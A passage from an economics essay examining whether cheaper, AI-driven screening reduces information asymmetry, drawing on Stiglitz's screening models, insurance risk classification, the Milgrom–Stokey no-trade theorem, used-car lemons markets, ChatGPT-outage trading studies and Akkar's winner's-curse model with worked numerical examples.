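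In his model, nobody takes the test if it costs more than the gap between the two types' output, here 1. If it costs less than the gap between the top output and the average, here 0.4, the pool cannot last. Between those costs, the pool can survive, but so can an outcome in which all productive workers pay for the test. If the test costs 0.5, for example, productive workers keep 1.5 in the second outcome. Everyone is then worse off than in the pool, but no productive worker can gain by being the only one to skip the test.

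A fall in the test's price can therefore lower average net income before raising it. While the test costs more than 0.4, pooling can continue and average income can stay at 1.6. Just below 0.4, pooling ends and average net income drops to about 1.36. As the price falls further, the average climbs back toward 1.6 but never exceeds it. Stiglitz's objection applies most strongly to moderately priced tests, because a machine test that costs almost nothing wastes almost nothing. Even a free test redistributes income, with each productive worker gaining 0.4 and each of the others losing 0.6.

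A ban on testing would restore the higher average income, but the government could not compensate productive workers for their loss, because without the test nobody knows who they are. Stiglitz therefore accepted that the outcome with testing was efficient in a limited sense. He still considered it socially undesirable by any standard that favours equality, because testing lowers total income and makes incomes less equal.

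A firm can sometimes stop workers from overstating their ability just by threatening to test them. If workers know their own ability and the firm can check it accurately at any finite cost, the firm can ask them to state it and impose a large fine for overstatement. Nobody then overstates, and the firm never has to run the test. Stiglitz saw a milder version of this in people who accept low pay until they have proved themselves. The method works less well if workers are unsure of their ability, if the test makes mistakes, or if workers dislike the risk of a fine.

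Screening can also be wasteful when people don't know their own ability. In *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation*, Stiglitz and Kosenko (2024) describe an equilibrium in which learning is cheap enough that everyone pays to discover their ability, and the more able then pay again to prove it. If the knowledge doesn't improve anyone's output, each person's expected payoff before learning their ability is lower than it would be if nobody found out.

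The incentives change when the employer pays for the test. A firm that secretly learned who was productive could hire those workers at the common wage of 1.6 and keep the other 0.4 of their output. But if it gave them different jobs, rivals might notice and bid their wages up to 2, and the firm would not recover the cost of the test. Stiglitz concluded that firms would spend less on this kind of information than the most able workers would like. Spending less is helpful when testing only redistributes income, but not when it would raise output.

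### When sorting workers raises output

Testing was wasteful in the example because workers produced the same amount wherever they worked. Suppose employers could also offer a specialist job in which productive workers produce 2.5 and the others produce nothing. Workers assigned to it at random would produce 1.5 on average, less than the 1.6 they produce in ordinary jobs, so employers don't offer it without a test. If a test costs 0.3, productive workers pay for it, take the specialist job and keep 2.2, while the others stay in ordinary jobs and earn 1. Average net income rises from 1.6 to 1.72.

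The test now raises total income because better placement adds 0.5 to each tested worker's output, more than the 0.3 the test costs. The less productive workers' pay still falls from 1.6 to 1.

Stiglitz also found cases with too little screening. Suppose three workers in ten are specialists who produce 2 in a skilled job but only 0.5 in an unskilled one. The others produce 1 in an unskilled job and nothing in a skilled one. Without a test, everyone does unskilled work for a wage equal to average output, 0.85, which is more than the specialists produce there. Moving a specialist to a skilled job raises output by 1.5 but the specialist's pay by only 1.15. If the test costs 1.3, nobody takes it, even though the extra output would exceed the cost.

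As specialists leave the unskilled pool, its wage rises toward 1, which makes the test less attractive to the specialists still in it. The test must cost less than 1 before all of them take it. At that point everyone gains, because people who are bad at the unskilled job no longer lower the wage of the workers left in the pool. In this version, cheaper screening corrects a market failure.

Teams create a similar problem. If slow workers hold up an assembly line more than fast workers speed it up, grouping workers of similar speed raises output. But one worker who pays for a test cannot change the mix of people on the line, so workers may not get tested even when testing everyone would benefit them all. A lower price makes them more likely to get tested.

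Pooling also causes inefficiencies that the simplest model leaves out. Stiglitz compared it to taxing the wages of productive workers and subsidizing the rest, which distorts how much each group chooses to work. Stiglitz and Kosenko similarly note that if good and bad products sell for the same price, firms make too many bad ones and too few good ones. Pooling may therefore be worse than screening in the long run, even if it looks better while supply is fixed.

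It is still unclear to what extent better matching changes the overall verdict. Stiglitz and Kosenko think the early results hold as long as workers don't differ much in their comparative advantages, meaning what each is relatively good at. They add that little research has explored what happens when the differences are large.

### Classifying insurance customers

In the theft-insurance example, separation leaves safe customers with only partial cover, in a position they value the same as a guaranteed $4,990 or so. A free and perfect test would let them buy full cover and keep $6,000, a gain of about $1,010 each. No one would lose, because unsafe customers would keep $3,000 as before.

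Perfect classification looks less attractive when compared with a single price for everyone. If 60 per cent of customers are unsafe, full cover at a single price costs each customer $7,800 and leaves them with $4,200. Classification then makes each unsafe customer $1,200 worse off and each safe customer $1,800 better off. Everyone has full cover either way, so the total gains and losses cancel out.

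Competition would not sustain a single price in this model, but regulation can. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, cite the European Union's ban on pricing insurance by gender and the American ban on pricing health insurance by health status. They add that a single price also protects people against classification risk, the chance of being identified as a bad risk and charged accordingly. Someone who doesn't yet know their type faces a 60 per cent chance of ending up with $3,000 and a 40 per cent chance of $6,000. With the example's assumed risk aversion, that gamble is worth about $4,076, or $124 less than a guaranteed $4,200.

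### Imperfect risk categories

In practice, classification puts people into groups that still contain both safe and unsafe customers. Its effect depends on whether the safe customers already subsidise the unsafe ones. In the original Rothschild–Stiglitz outcome they don't, because each policy breaks even. Later models by Hajime Miyazaki, Charles Wilson and Spence allow a subsidy between policies. If safe customers pay a little extra to make the unsafe customers' policy cheaper, unsafe customers have less reason to pose as safe. Insurers can then offer safe customers more cover, and both types gain.

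The subsidy is worthwhile for safe customers only if there are not too many unsafe ones. In the theft example, the limit is about 1.16 unsafe customers for each safe one, or 54 per cent of the group. The following table shows the outcome for groups with different shares of unsafe customers.

| Unsafe customers in the group | Unsafe customer is left with | Cover sold to a safe customer | Safe customer's position is worth a certain |
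|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | $3,000 | $3,025 | $4,990 |
| 40% | $3,740 | $6,180 | $5,090 |
| 20% | $4,840 | $9,430 | $5,460 |

Suppose 60 per cent of customers are unsafe, and a model uses parking records to divide them into two equal groups. If the groups are 65 and 55 per cent unsafe, the model reduces the insurers' uncertainty but doesn't change anyone's policy, because both groups are above the limit. If the groups are 80 and 40 per cent unsafe, customers in the first group keep the same policies, while both safe and unsafe customers in the second get better ones.

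In a market where only 40 per cent of customers are unsafe, the subsidy already exists. A model that splits these customers into one group that is 60 per cent unsafe and another that is 20 per cent unsafe hurts everyone in the first group and helps everyone in the second. In the first group, unsafe customers lose $740 each, and safe customers lose about $100 each although their own risk has not changed. Even perfect classification would harm unsafe customers in this market, reducing what they have left from $3,740 to $3,000.

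Hoy (1982), in *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, compared outcomes with and without imperfect categories under several definitions of equilibrium. Categorization helped some customers without hurting others only when the market had no subsidies to begin with.

In 1986, Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow showed that if sorting customers into categories costs nothing, those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. As Crocker and Snow (2013) explain in *The Theory of Risk Classification*, a government could arrange this compensation through taxes and subsidies on policies, even if it knows no more about individual customers than insurers do. Without the compensation, some customers are left worse off by the sorting.

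Casey Rothschild (2011), in *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets*, extended the argument to categories that cost money to establish. In his scheme, the government replaces the private subsidy with compulsory partial insurance before allowing insurers to classify customers. In the market where 40 per cent of customers are unsafe, it could require everyone to buy about $4,940 of cover for $2,960, the fair price for the average risk. Unsafe customers would receive the same subsidy as before, and private insurers would sell additional cover. Dividing customers into the 60 and 20 per cent groups would then help the 20 per cent group without harming the other.

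The government has to know the size of the existing subsidy to set this policy correctly. It may not know this when classification technology is changing rapidly, as with genetic testing, so Dionne and Rothschild urge extreme caution in applying the argument in such cases.

### When cheap screening must help

In these models, cheap screening can help in two kinds of market. The first is a market that has collapsed, as Akerlof's did. A free public test cannot reduce the surplus there, because there is no trade to disrupt, but it increases the surplus only if it is accurate enough to get some of the goods sold. Owners will pay for a test themselves only if the sale is worth more to them than the test costs. The second is a market that already separates people through schooling or limited insurance cover, where an accurate test that costs less than these methods can do the same sorting with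 less waste.

The gain in the second case depends on employers or insurers dropping the older method, and they may keep it if the new test measures something else. Stiglitz modeled a job market in which output depends on two traits, each with its own test. Once employers sort people by one trait, testing for the other raises a worker's pay by too little to cover the cost of the test. The market can then keep using the more expensive test, even if everyone would be better off with the cheaper one.

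A test can do more harm in a market where different types are pooled but still trade. It raises total surplus there only if the gains from new trade, better matching or better incentives exceed the cost of the test and the losses from any trade it disrupts. The 60 unclassified cars show how a free test can fail this condition. In the car and job markets, a test that is free, perfectly accurate and visible to all cannot reduce total surplus, though it can make less productive workers much poorer. In insurance, even a perfect test can reduce welfare, judged before people know their type, if full cover was previously sold at a single price.

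Zhang and Zhang's more optimistic result depends on assumptions that remove most of these problems. In their basic model, welfare approaches its maximum as AI-generated signals become more precise. The signals have no cost, nobody can manipulate them, and neither side minds risk, so classification risk does no harm. Outside such a model, people may find ways to fake a cheap signal, and buyers with private tests may leave the worst goods to less informed rivals.

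## Does less asymmetry mean more trade or less?

Marwala and Hurwitz expect machines to reduce the volume of trade, whereas Akerlof's model implies that removing an asymmetry restores lost sales. Both can be right, because better information increases trade that comes from people wanting different things and reduces trade that comes from people believing different things.

### A good worth $10 or $15

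Marwala and Hurwitz base their prediction on one example. A seller thinks a good is worth $10 and a buyer thinks it is worth $15. They agree on $13, so the seller believes he has made $3 and the buyer believes he has made $2. Marwala and Hurwitz argue that if both knew the good's true value, they could not both believe they had gained, so they would not trade.

The example doesn't make clear what the two figures mean. They could be private values, which differ because people have different tastes or uses for a good. Suppose the good is a child's bicycle that the seller's daughter has outgrown and the buyer's son would ride every day. Both gain from trading at $13, and neither is mistaken. The sale creates a surplus of $5, and would still do so if each knew everything about the bicycle and the other person. More information could even save the sale, since a seller who wrongly thinks the buyer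 would pay $20 may hold out for $18.

The figures could instead be guesses at a common value, which is the same for everyone but uncertain. Suppose the good is a gift card with an unknown balance, and it sells for $13. If the balance turns out to be $12, the seller gains $1 and the buyer loses $1. Whatever the balance, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the sale only moves money between them. If both could check the balance first, they would have no reason to trade, and society would lose nothing from the missing sale.

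Marwala and Hurwitz probably assumed a common value, since they wrote of "the true value of the underlying commodity". Their prediction of less trade is plausible in that case, but the trades that disappear never created any surplus.

### Why rational traders refuse a bet

Even when a good has a common value, rational people might not trade on their private information. The owner of the gift card should wonder why anyone would offer $13 for it, and the buyer should wonder why the owner would accept.

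Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this suspicion into a theorem. They began with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, and asked whether the trader should use it to speculate. Their theorem rests on four conditions:

- Earlier trading has used up all the gains from trade, so no further exchange could help one person without hurting another.
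- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- Traders agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely each report would be if the crop were good or bad. They may start with different beliefs about the crop itself, although a shared prior belief is the simplest case.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone finds it acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

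Under these conditions, private information gives people no reason to trade. If everyone strictly dislikes risk, no trade happens at all. Suppose everyone would accept some trade after the reports arrived. They could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose, and all of them would have expected to gain or at least break even. But the first condition rules out such an agreement. Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

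Milgrom and Stokey illustrated the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. The version below keeps their probabilities and adds names and a harvest. Ann wins if the harvest is good and Ben wins if it is bad. There are five possible weather patterns, and Ann and Ben each have partial information about which one has occurred.

| Weather pattern | Probability | Chance of a good harvest | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
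|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose pattern 3 occurs. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which also gives him a two-thirds chance. If they consider nothing else, both accept.

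Now suppose each also considers what the other's acceptance implies. Ben would refuse under pattern 1, because he would know that a good harvest was likely. So if Ann knew that the pattern was 1 or 2 and Ben accepted, she would conclude that it was 2, which gives her only a 25 per cent chance, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse if he knew that the pattern was 4 or 5. So when Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, she can infer from Ben's acceptance that it is 3, where the odds are even, and she refuses if she dislikes risk at all.

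If people are fully rational, the theorem undermines the idea that asymmetry drives trade, because they already refuse the bets that machines are supposed to eliminate. Marwala and Hurwitz could reply that people are not fully rational and many accept bets, as Ann and Ben first did. Rational machines might then reduce betting, but they would do so by reasoning better about why the other side wants to trade, even if the two sides still had different information.

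Traders might still bet against each other if they all had the same data. Milgrom and Stokey showed that a public announcement can lead to trade if people disagree about how much more likely the announcement would be in one state of the world than in another. Two machines that use different statistical models to interpret the same crop report could therefore take opposite sides of a trade.

Real financial markets are busy, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must often fail. People sell shares because they need cash, and they disagree about what news means. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes Milgrom and Stokey's closing question about why traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it.

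### When sellers learn more

In Akerlof's used-car market, trade collapses because owners know more than buyers. Levin showed that making owners even better informed affects both demand and supply, so trade may not fall further. Demand falls because owners become better at holding back good cars, which makes buyers warier. Supply can rise because owners also change the prices they will accept.

An example with equal numbers of three kinds of car shows both effects. A lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer. A melon, or mid-quality car, is worth $4,000 and $6,000, and a peach is worth $10,000 and $11,000. Buyers are plentiful, so they pay what the cars on offer are worth to them on average.

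| What owners know | What buyers know | Cars sold | Surplus per three cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | All | $4,000 |
| Whether the car is a lemon | Nothing | Lemons | $1,000 |
| Exactly which kind it is | Nothing | Lemons and melons | $3,000 |
| Exactly which kind it is | Exactly which kind it is | All | $4,000 |

When nobody can tell the cars apart, the average car is worth $5,333 to its owner and $6,667 to a buyer, and every car sells. Once owners can recognise lemons, those with a better car know it is worth $7,000 to them on average. Buyers won't pay that much for a car that might be a lemon, so only the lemons sell.

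If owners can also tell melons from peaches, those with a melon learn that it is worth only $4,000 to them. Buyers will pay $4,500 for a mix of lemons and melons, so both kinds sell. Sales thus fall from three out of three cars to one, then rise to two, even though buyers have learned nothing.

In the table's last row, buyers learn what owners know and every car sells. This fits Levin's result on making private information public, but that result requires demand to slope downward, which it can fail to do under adverse selection. In the earlier market where 80 cars in 100 were good and a partial test reduced sales, buyers without the test would pay $6,000 for a car but not $5,000, because owners would keep the good cars at the lower price.

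The effect of a new diagnostic tool therefore depends on who sees the results. Cowen and Tabarrok's essay in Cato Unbound describes smartphone apps that read fault codes from a car's diagnostic port and can help drivers catch dishonest mechanics. If only the owner sees the codes, the app could raise or lower car sales. If the codes go into a record that buyers can check, it is more likely to raise them.

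### Labels designed to maximise sales

Full disclosure does not always produce the most sales. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) studies what an organisation with data on quality should reveal to maximise sales. One example is a university that designs its grades to get as many graduates hired as possible.

With their simplest set of numbers, scaled up and applied to this example, the university has 100 graduates, 25 of them skilled. A week's work by a skilled graduate is worth $1,000 to an employer, and skilled graduates won't accept less than $500 for it. A week's work by any of the other 75 is worth nothing, but they still want at least $125. Without grades, employers can't tell the graduates apart, so they will pay at most the average value of $250. Skilled graduates won't work for that, and the others' work is worth nothing, so nobody gets hired.

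If grades reveal everyone's skill, employers hire the 25 skilled graduates, for a total surplus of $12,500. But the university serves its own purpose better by giving the same top grade to the skilled graduates and 25 others. The average graduate with that grade is worth $500 to employers, so they hire all 50 at that wage. Hiring doubles, but the surplus falls to $9,375 because the 25 unskilled graduates now spend their time on worthless work. The unskilled graduates get the entire surplus, while the skilled ones earn only the minimum they would accept.

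When goods come in many levels of quality, the labels that maximise sales pair goods that are worth selling with goods that are not. The best goods worth selling are paired with the worst of the others that still sell. Such labels can be worthwhile if sales benefit people other than the buyer and seller. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras suggest that very detailed credit scores could leave too few people with access to credit, and that hiring disadvantaged workers may have benefits beyond the job itself. Without such benefits, full disclosure gives the highest surplus. It also gives the most sales in Akerlof's market, where every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

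### Used-car sales

Cowen and Tabarrok cite the number of used cars sold as their main evidence that the lemons problem has mostly gone away. Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012, compared with 14.5 million new ones. Used cars cost about a third as much on average, so the new and used markets were each worth around $330 billion. They argue that there are not enough lemons to sustain so many sales.

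The figures do show that the market hasn't collapsed. But Cowen and Tabarrok credit mileage laws and online records with improving information, and a single year's sales cannot show how much those changes added to trade. Cowen and Tabarrok acknowledged that Americans already traded used cars extensively in 1970, before the changes.

Gans offered other explanations in his reply in Cato Unbound. Cars have become more durable, so each is likely to have more owners. People have also become wealthier and may want to replace their cars sooner. Causation could also run the other way, since a larger market gives intermediaries more reason to solve the information problem. The ratio of used to new sales is especially hard to interpret because a car can be sold new only once but used many times. If every car has four owners instead of three, used sales rise from two to three per new car, even if buyers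 know no more than before.

### Photographs on eBay Motors

A study of online car auctions gives more direct evidence, because it follows what happened when disclosure became easier. Lewis (2009) examined 82,538 eBay Motors listings in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, an early version of an article published in 2011. Three-quarters of the cars sold on the site went to buyers in another state, who could not easily inspect them before bidding. Sellers could post photographs and descriptions, and any serious misrepresentation was fraud.

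Lewis used an example to explain why the cost of disclosure matters. A peach is worth $2,000 to its seller and $2,500 to a buyer, an apple $1,500 and $1,800, and a lemon $1,000 and $1,100. If sellers cannot prove quality, only lemons sell. If proof costs $400, peaches sell too, because the $500 gain from selling one covers the cost. Apples sell only if proof costs $300 or less.

Cheaper disclosure doesn't always increase the number of cars for sale, however. In an appendix, Lewis described how cheaper disclosure brings in good cars whose quality the owners can now prove, but also lowers what buyers expect of cars without proof. Some owners who still find proof too expensive then don't list cars they would have listed before.

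In the auctions, a tenth photograph was associated with a price about 1.75 per cent higher, or roughly $190 for the average car. Since sellers may post more photographs of better cars, Lewis also looked at dealers who switched to professional listing software, which made photographs easier to post. These dealers then posted about ten more per car than dealers who did not switch, and the extra photographs raised prices.

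The extra photographs had no detectable effect on the share of cars sold in the full sample of dealers, but they increased it in a smaller sample of dealers who had changed software at most once. The difference may be partly because sellers who can prove a car's quality also hold out for a higher price. Only 28 per cent of listed cars sold, mainly because many sellers set a secret minimum price. The data also leave out cars that owners never listed, which are the ones easier disclosure should bring into the market.

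### Share trading when ChatGPT is down

Marwala and Hurwitz's prediction is most plausible in financial markets, where common values matter most. Researchers have tested how artificial intelligence affects share trading by studying outages of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which are useful because they are unplanned and have little to do with the stock market.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT had been increasing it. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news. The study covered eight outages in 2023, and volume fell by about 10 per cent of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from Singapore Management University. The decline began only about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to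 analyse information rather than to place orders.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found that trading volume among retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves, was 5.6 per cent lower during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 than at the same times of day on the five previous trading days. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail trades began to match sentiment as measured by AI almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and stopped matching it during outages.

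These findings contradict a simple version of the prediction, that more artificial intelligence always means less trade. They don't test the all-machine market that Marwala and Hurwitz described, because only some investors used ChatGPT. ChatGPT may even have widened the gap in knowledge between investors. Chong reports that trading fell more among institutions than among retail investors, and that the researchers concluded the technology increases institutions' information advantage.

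The studies also disagree about whether the extra trading was useful. Both found that during outages prices were less volatile and trades moved them less. Cheng and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and linked AI-assisted trading to more informative prices in the long run, whereas He attributed it to a fall in overreaction. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by retail investors tended to push prices down briefly before they recovered, as one would expect if investors had overreacted together. The statistical evidence for this pattern is fairly weak, and He found no similar pattern for buying within the day. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* allows for both effects in a model where the technology first makes prices more efficient and then less so, as more investors make the same errors.

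Outages also reveal little about trading programs that run without a chatbot. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied programs that trade cryptocurrencies on the Ethereum network. On the day of an eight-hour outage of AI coding services, the number of addresses releasing new trading software fell by about a third, but programs already in use kept trading as usual.

Wu's data also give some evidence about a market where machines have much of the same information. Many of these programs look for price differences between exchanges, using records that any program can read. They still trade heavily, but compete on speed and capital rather than information. They often trade with pools that set prices by a formula. The formula doesn't account for why someone wants to trade, so the pools can't refuse a bet as Ann and Ben would.

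### Why volume is a poor measure of efficiency

In a count of sales, a trade that creates surplus counts the same as one that only transfers money or one that destroys value. Wu's data include "sandwich attacks", in which a program detects someone's pending order to buy a token, buys the token first, and sells it after the order pushes up the price. Each attack adds two trades to the day's volume, but the program profits at the expense of the person who placed the order.

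Volume can also fall because a market works better. Suppose a family buys a used car, finds it too small, and sells it to someone it suits. If better information had led the second buyer to the car first, that person would still have ended up with it, but after one sale instead of two. Marwala and Hurwitz could therefore be right that trade will fall while efficiency rises, even for goods with private values.

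In Milgrom and Stokey's model, after traders receive their private reports, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades but the change in prices reveals all of their combined information.

A more informative test of the lemons problem would compare the cars that owners sell with cars of the same age and mileage that they keep. If the cars they keep are consistently better, asymmetry may still be preventing worthwhile sales, even in a busy market. Lewis cites a 2006 study by Adams, Hosken and Newberry that looked directly for adverse selection among used Corvettes sold on eBay and found little evidence of it.

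## Can better-informed buyers make a market less efficient?

A free, exact test whose results everyone can see cannot reduce the total surplus from used cars. But firms that screen by machine usually keep their results private, and those results contain errors. When several buyers test the same asset privately, the one who ends up with it may be the one whose test was wrong, a problem economists call the winner's curse. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) shows that the winner's curse can worsen as buyers' information improves.

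### Two buyers with private tests

In Akkar's model, a seller offers an asset to buyers one at a time, in random order, until one agrees to buy it. No buyer knows how many others have already refused. The asset's quality is either high or low, and a sale creates surplus only if the quality is high. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, the seller may know nothing about the quality.

The example below uses the probabilities from one of Akkar's examples. A farmer owns a plot worth $6,000 as pasture. A fruit grower would value it at $10,000 if it has water underneath and at nothing if it doesn't, and half of all such plots have water. Selling a plot with water creates $4,000 of surplus, while selling a dry one destroys $6,000. Each grower has a private test for water that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the farmer sells to the first grower who will pay $6,000.

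With only one grower, a plot that passes the test has an 80 per cent chance of water and is worth $8,000 on average, so the grower buys it. The surplus averages $1,000 per plot, including plots that don't sell.

If there are two growers, the second sees a plot only after the first has refused it. If the plot then passes the second grower's test, the two results cancel out, and the chance of water is back to 50 per cent. The plot is worth $5,000 on average, but the second grower pays $6,000 for it.

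A grower who knew about the earlier refusal would not buy. But growers can't tell whether they are first or second, and a plot that passes is worth about $7,270 on average across the two cases, so they buy every plot that passes. Second growers buy 16 per cent of all plots, and these purchases reduce the average surplus to $840.

The loss arises because the results are private. If both growers could see both results, they would buy only plots that passed twice, and the average surplus would be $1,160.

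### Rechecking passes and rechecking failures

Suppose new software gives each grower a second check. Among plots that passed the first check, it rejects half of the dry ones and wrongly rejects about 3 per cent of those with water. Among plots that failed, it passes half of those with water and wrongly passes about 3 per cent of the dry ones.

| Average surplus per plot | One grower | Two growers |
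|---|---|---|
| Original test only | $1,000 | $840 |
| Growers recheck plots that passed | $1,250 | $1,329 |
| Growers recheck plots that failed | $1,125 | $782 |

Either check helps a grower who has no rivals. But when two growers compete, rechecking the failures makes the market less efficient than it was with the cruder test.

Akkar calls information a negative override if it turns an acceptance into a refusal, and a positive override if it does the reverse. Lenders use these terms when an employee overrules a computer's credit score.

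Negative overrides never reduce surplus in the model. Some plots no longer sell, but in the example 94 per cent of these are dry. The general reason is that each buyer refused while only suspecting that the others had refused too. If they all did refuse, the asset is even less promising than each buyer thought, so it should stay with its owner.

Positive overrides lead to sales of plots that both growers would otherwise have refused. Only 43 per cent of these plots have water, which makes them worth about $4,320 on average, below the $6,000 price. Growers still buy them because they look the same as plots that no one else has tested.

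Akkar proved that a positive override cannot raise surplus unless the buyer would still want the asset after learning that everyone else had refused it. For a pass-or-fail test and *n* buyers, this exception requires

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × *F*ⁿ⁻¹ × *G* ≥ *c*/(1 − *c*).

*ρ* is the share of assets that are good, and *c* is the seller's value as a fraction of what a good asset is worth to a buyer. *F* is a good asset's probability of failing the test divided by a bad asset's, and *G* is the same ratio for passing. In the example, the left side is 1 × 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the right side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the condition fails. If the plot were worth only $4,000 to the farmer, the right side would be about 0.67, the condition would hold, and rechecking failures would raise the average surplus from $2,160 to $2,171.

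These results do not depend on the fixed price of $6,000. Akkar also let buyers make their own take-it-or-leave-it offers, and found that every level of surplus this produced could also arise when buyers never offered more than the least the seller would accept.

### Adding more buyers

More buyers mean more tests, but also more chances for a bad asset to pass one by mistake. Under the original test, each additional grower reduces the surplus.

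| Number of growers | Plots with water that sell | Dry plots that sell | Average surplus per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | $840 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | $520 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 59% | $226 |

With five growers, a grower who bought every plot that passed would lose money. So growers also refuse some plots that pass, until buying one only breaks even and the surplus is zero.

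In Akkar's theorem, the effect of adding buyers depends on whether a test can ever prove that an asset is good. If it can, surplus eventually rises toward the full-information level as the number of buyers grows, at least in the equilibrium where buyers are choosiest. If the growers' test passed 75 per cent of plots with water and never passed a dry one, the average surplus would be $1,500 with one grower and $1,875 with two, and would approach the maximum of $2,000 as more growers were added.

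If even a test's best result leaves some doubt, surplus eventually falls toward what it would be if nobody had a test. Most statistical scores leave such doubt because, although they may be accurate on average, a high score rarely rules out a bad asset.

Akkar cites earlier work by Michael Riordan showing that an extra bidder can also lower surplus in auctions. But the winner of an auction had the most favourable estimate of all the bidders, while a buyer in Akkar's market only had a more favourable estimate than the buyers the seller had already visited.

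### Should a regulator hide information?

Akkar then asked what a regulator should do if it could limit what buyers learn, for example by banning the use of certain data. The best policy generally lets buyers see good news only if it would justify buying even after every other buyer had refused, rather than just after the expected number of refusals.

With two growers and the original test, the regulator would report about 14 per cent of passes, chosen at random, as failures. An earlier refusal would then be weaker evidence that a plot was dry, and the average surplus would rise from $840 to $862. Revealing earlier refusals would raise the surplus further, back to $1,000, because the second grower would never buy.

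The regulator also needs to know how accurate the tests are and how many buyers there are to hide the right amount. A simpler rule treats the two kinds of override differently. Akkar quotes 2024 European Central Bank guidelines that tell lenders to be "more restrictive with positive overrides than with negative ones". Regulators have mostly justified such rules by doubting lenders' judgement, but Akkar's model supports them even when each lender uses its information correctly.

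### When only some buyers are informed

In Akkar's model, all buyers have equally good tests. *Adverse Selection with Heterogeneously Informed Agents* (Davoodalhosseini, 2018) models a market in which only some buyers can recognise good assets, for example because some investment funds have better analysts or software. Sellers know which buyers are informed and choose which kind to approach, but each seller gets only one chance to meet a buyer.

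Uninformed buyers pay a price based on the average quality of what sellers bring them. Informed buyers pay more for a good asset, but there are few of them, so a seller who looks for one may not find one available. Owners of good assets who value them most take that risk, while the rest sell to uninformed buyers.

When more buyers become informed, more owners of good assets try to reach them. The average quality offered to uninformed buyers falls, and so does the price they pay, which drives away more owners of good assets. Too many sellers then compete for the informed buyers, and many good assets stay unsold.

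In one of Davoodalhosseini's numerical examples, there are as many buyers as sellers, and three-quarters of the assets are good. A good asset is worth $1,210 to a buyer and between zero and $1,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $200 to a buyer and nothing to its owner. When hardly any buyers are informed, the model's equations imply that 96 per cent of sellers find a buyer, and the uninformed buyers pay about $947.

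If 10 per cent of buyers are informed, about 26 per cent of sellers approach them, and most of these sellers fail to sell. Only 84 per cent of all sellers find a buyer, the price uninformed buyers pay drops to about $869, and total surplus falls by about 9 per cent.

Davoodalhosseini showed that adding informed buyers can raise or lower surplus, and that some markets have several equilibria. Once informed buyers are common enough, all the owners of good assets may deal with them, and additional informed buyers then give those owners more chances to sell. The congestion also depends on each seller meeting only one buyer, which may poorly describe markets where sellers can quickly try another.

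The technology may become more attractive as more buyers adopt it, even when adoption reduces total surplus. Davoodalhosseini found that taxing or subsidising it can sometimes lead the market to a better equilibrium, but a government would need to know how much the technology costs different buyers and which equilibrium the market is in.

### How competition changes the value of a test

Lester, Shourideh and colleagues (2016), in *Screening and Adverse Selection in Frictional Markets*, studied buyers who offer menus of prices and quantities. The menus work like Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance policies, because a seller can reveal that an asset is good by agreeing to sell only part of it at a higher price. Some sellers get offers from two buyers and others from only one, and competition is stronger when more sellers get two.

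Surplus depends on how much of the good assets buyers can buy without tempting owners of bad assets to choose the contract meant for good assets. These owners are less tempted when buyers offer better terms for bad assets, and more tempted when buyers offer better terms for good ones.

When competition is weak, buyers earn most of their profit from bad assets. More competition then mainly improves the terms for those assets, which allows more trade in good ones. When competition is already strong, more of it mainly improves the terms for good assets, and trade in them shrinks. If adverse selection is mild, surplus is highest when each seller faces only one buyer.

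Giving buyers a noisy signal of quality also has mixed effects. Lester and colleagues found that it raises surplus if adverse selection is severe and competition is weak, but can lower it if adverse selection is mild or competition is strong. The same screening tool could therefore raise surplus in a market with one dominant dealer and lower it in a more competitive one.

### When private tests work well

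Private tests can work much better when sellers keep meeting new buyers and every sale creates some surplus. Diego Moreno and John Wooders showed in *Decentralized Trade Mitigates the Lemons Problem* (2010) that, even without tests, such a market can create more surplus than one with a single price, because both good and bad assets eventually sell. Hämäläinen (2024) added private tests that occasionally give almost conclusive evidence in *Information requirement for efficient decentralized screening*.

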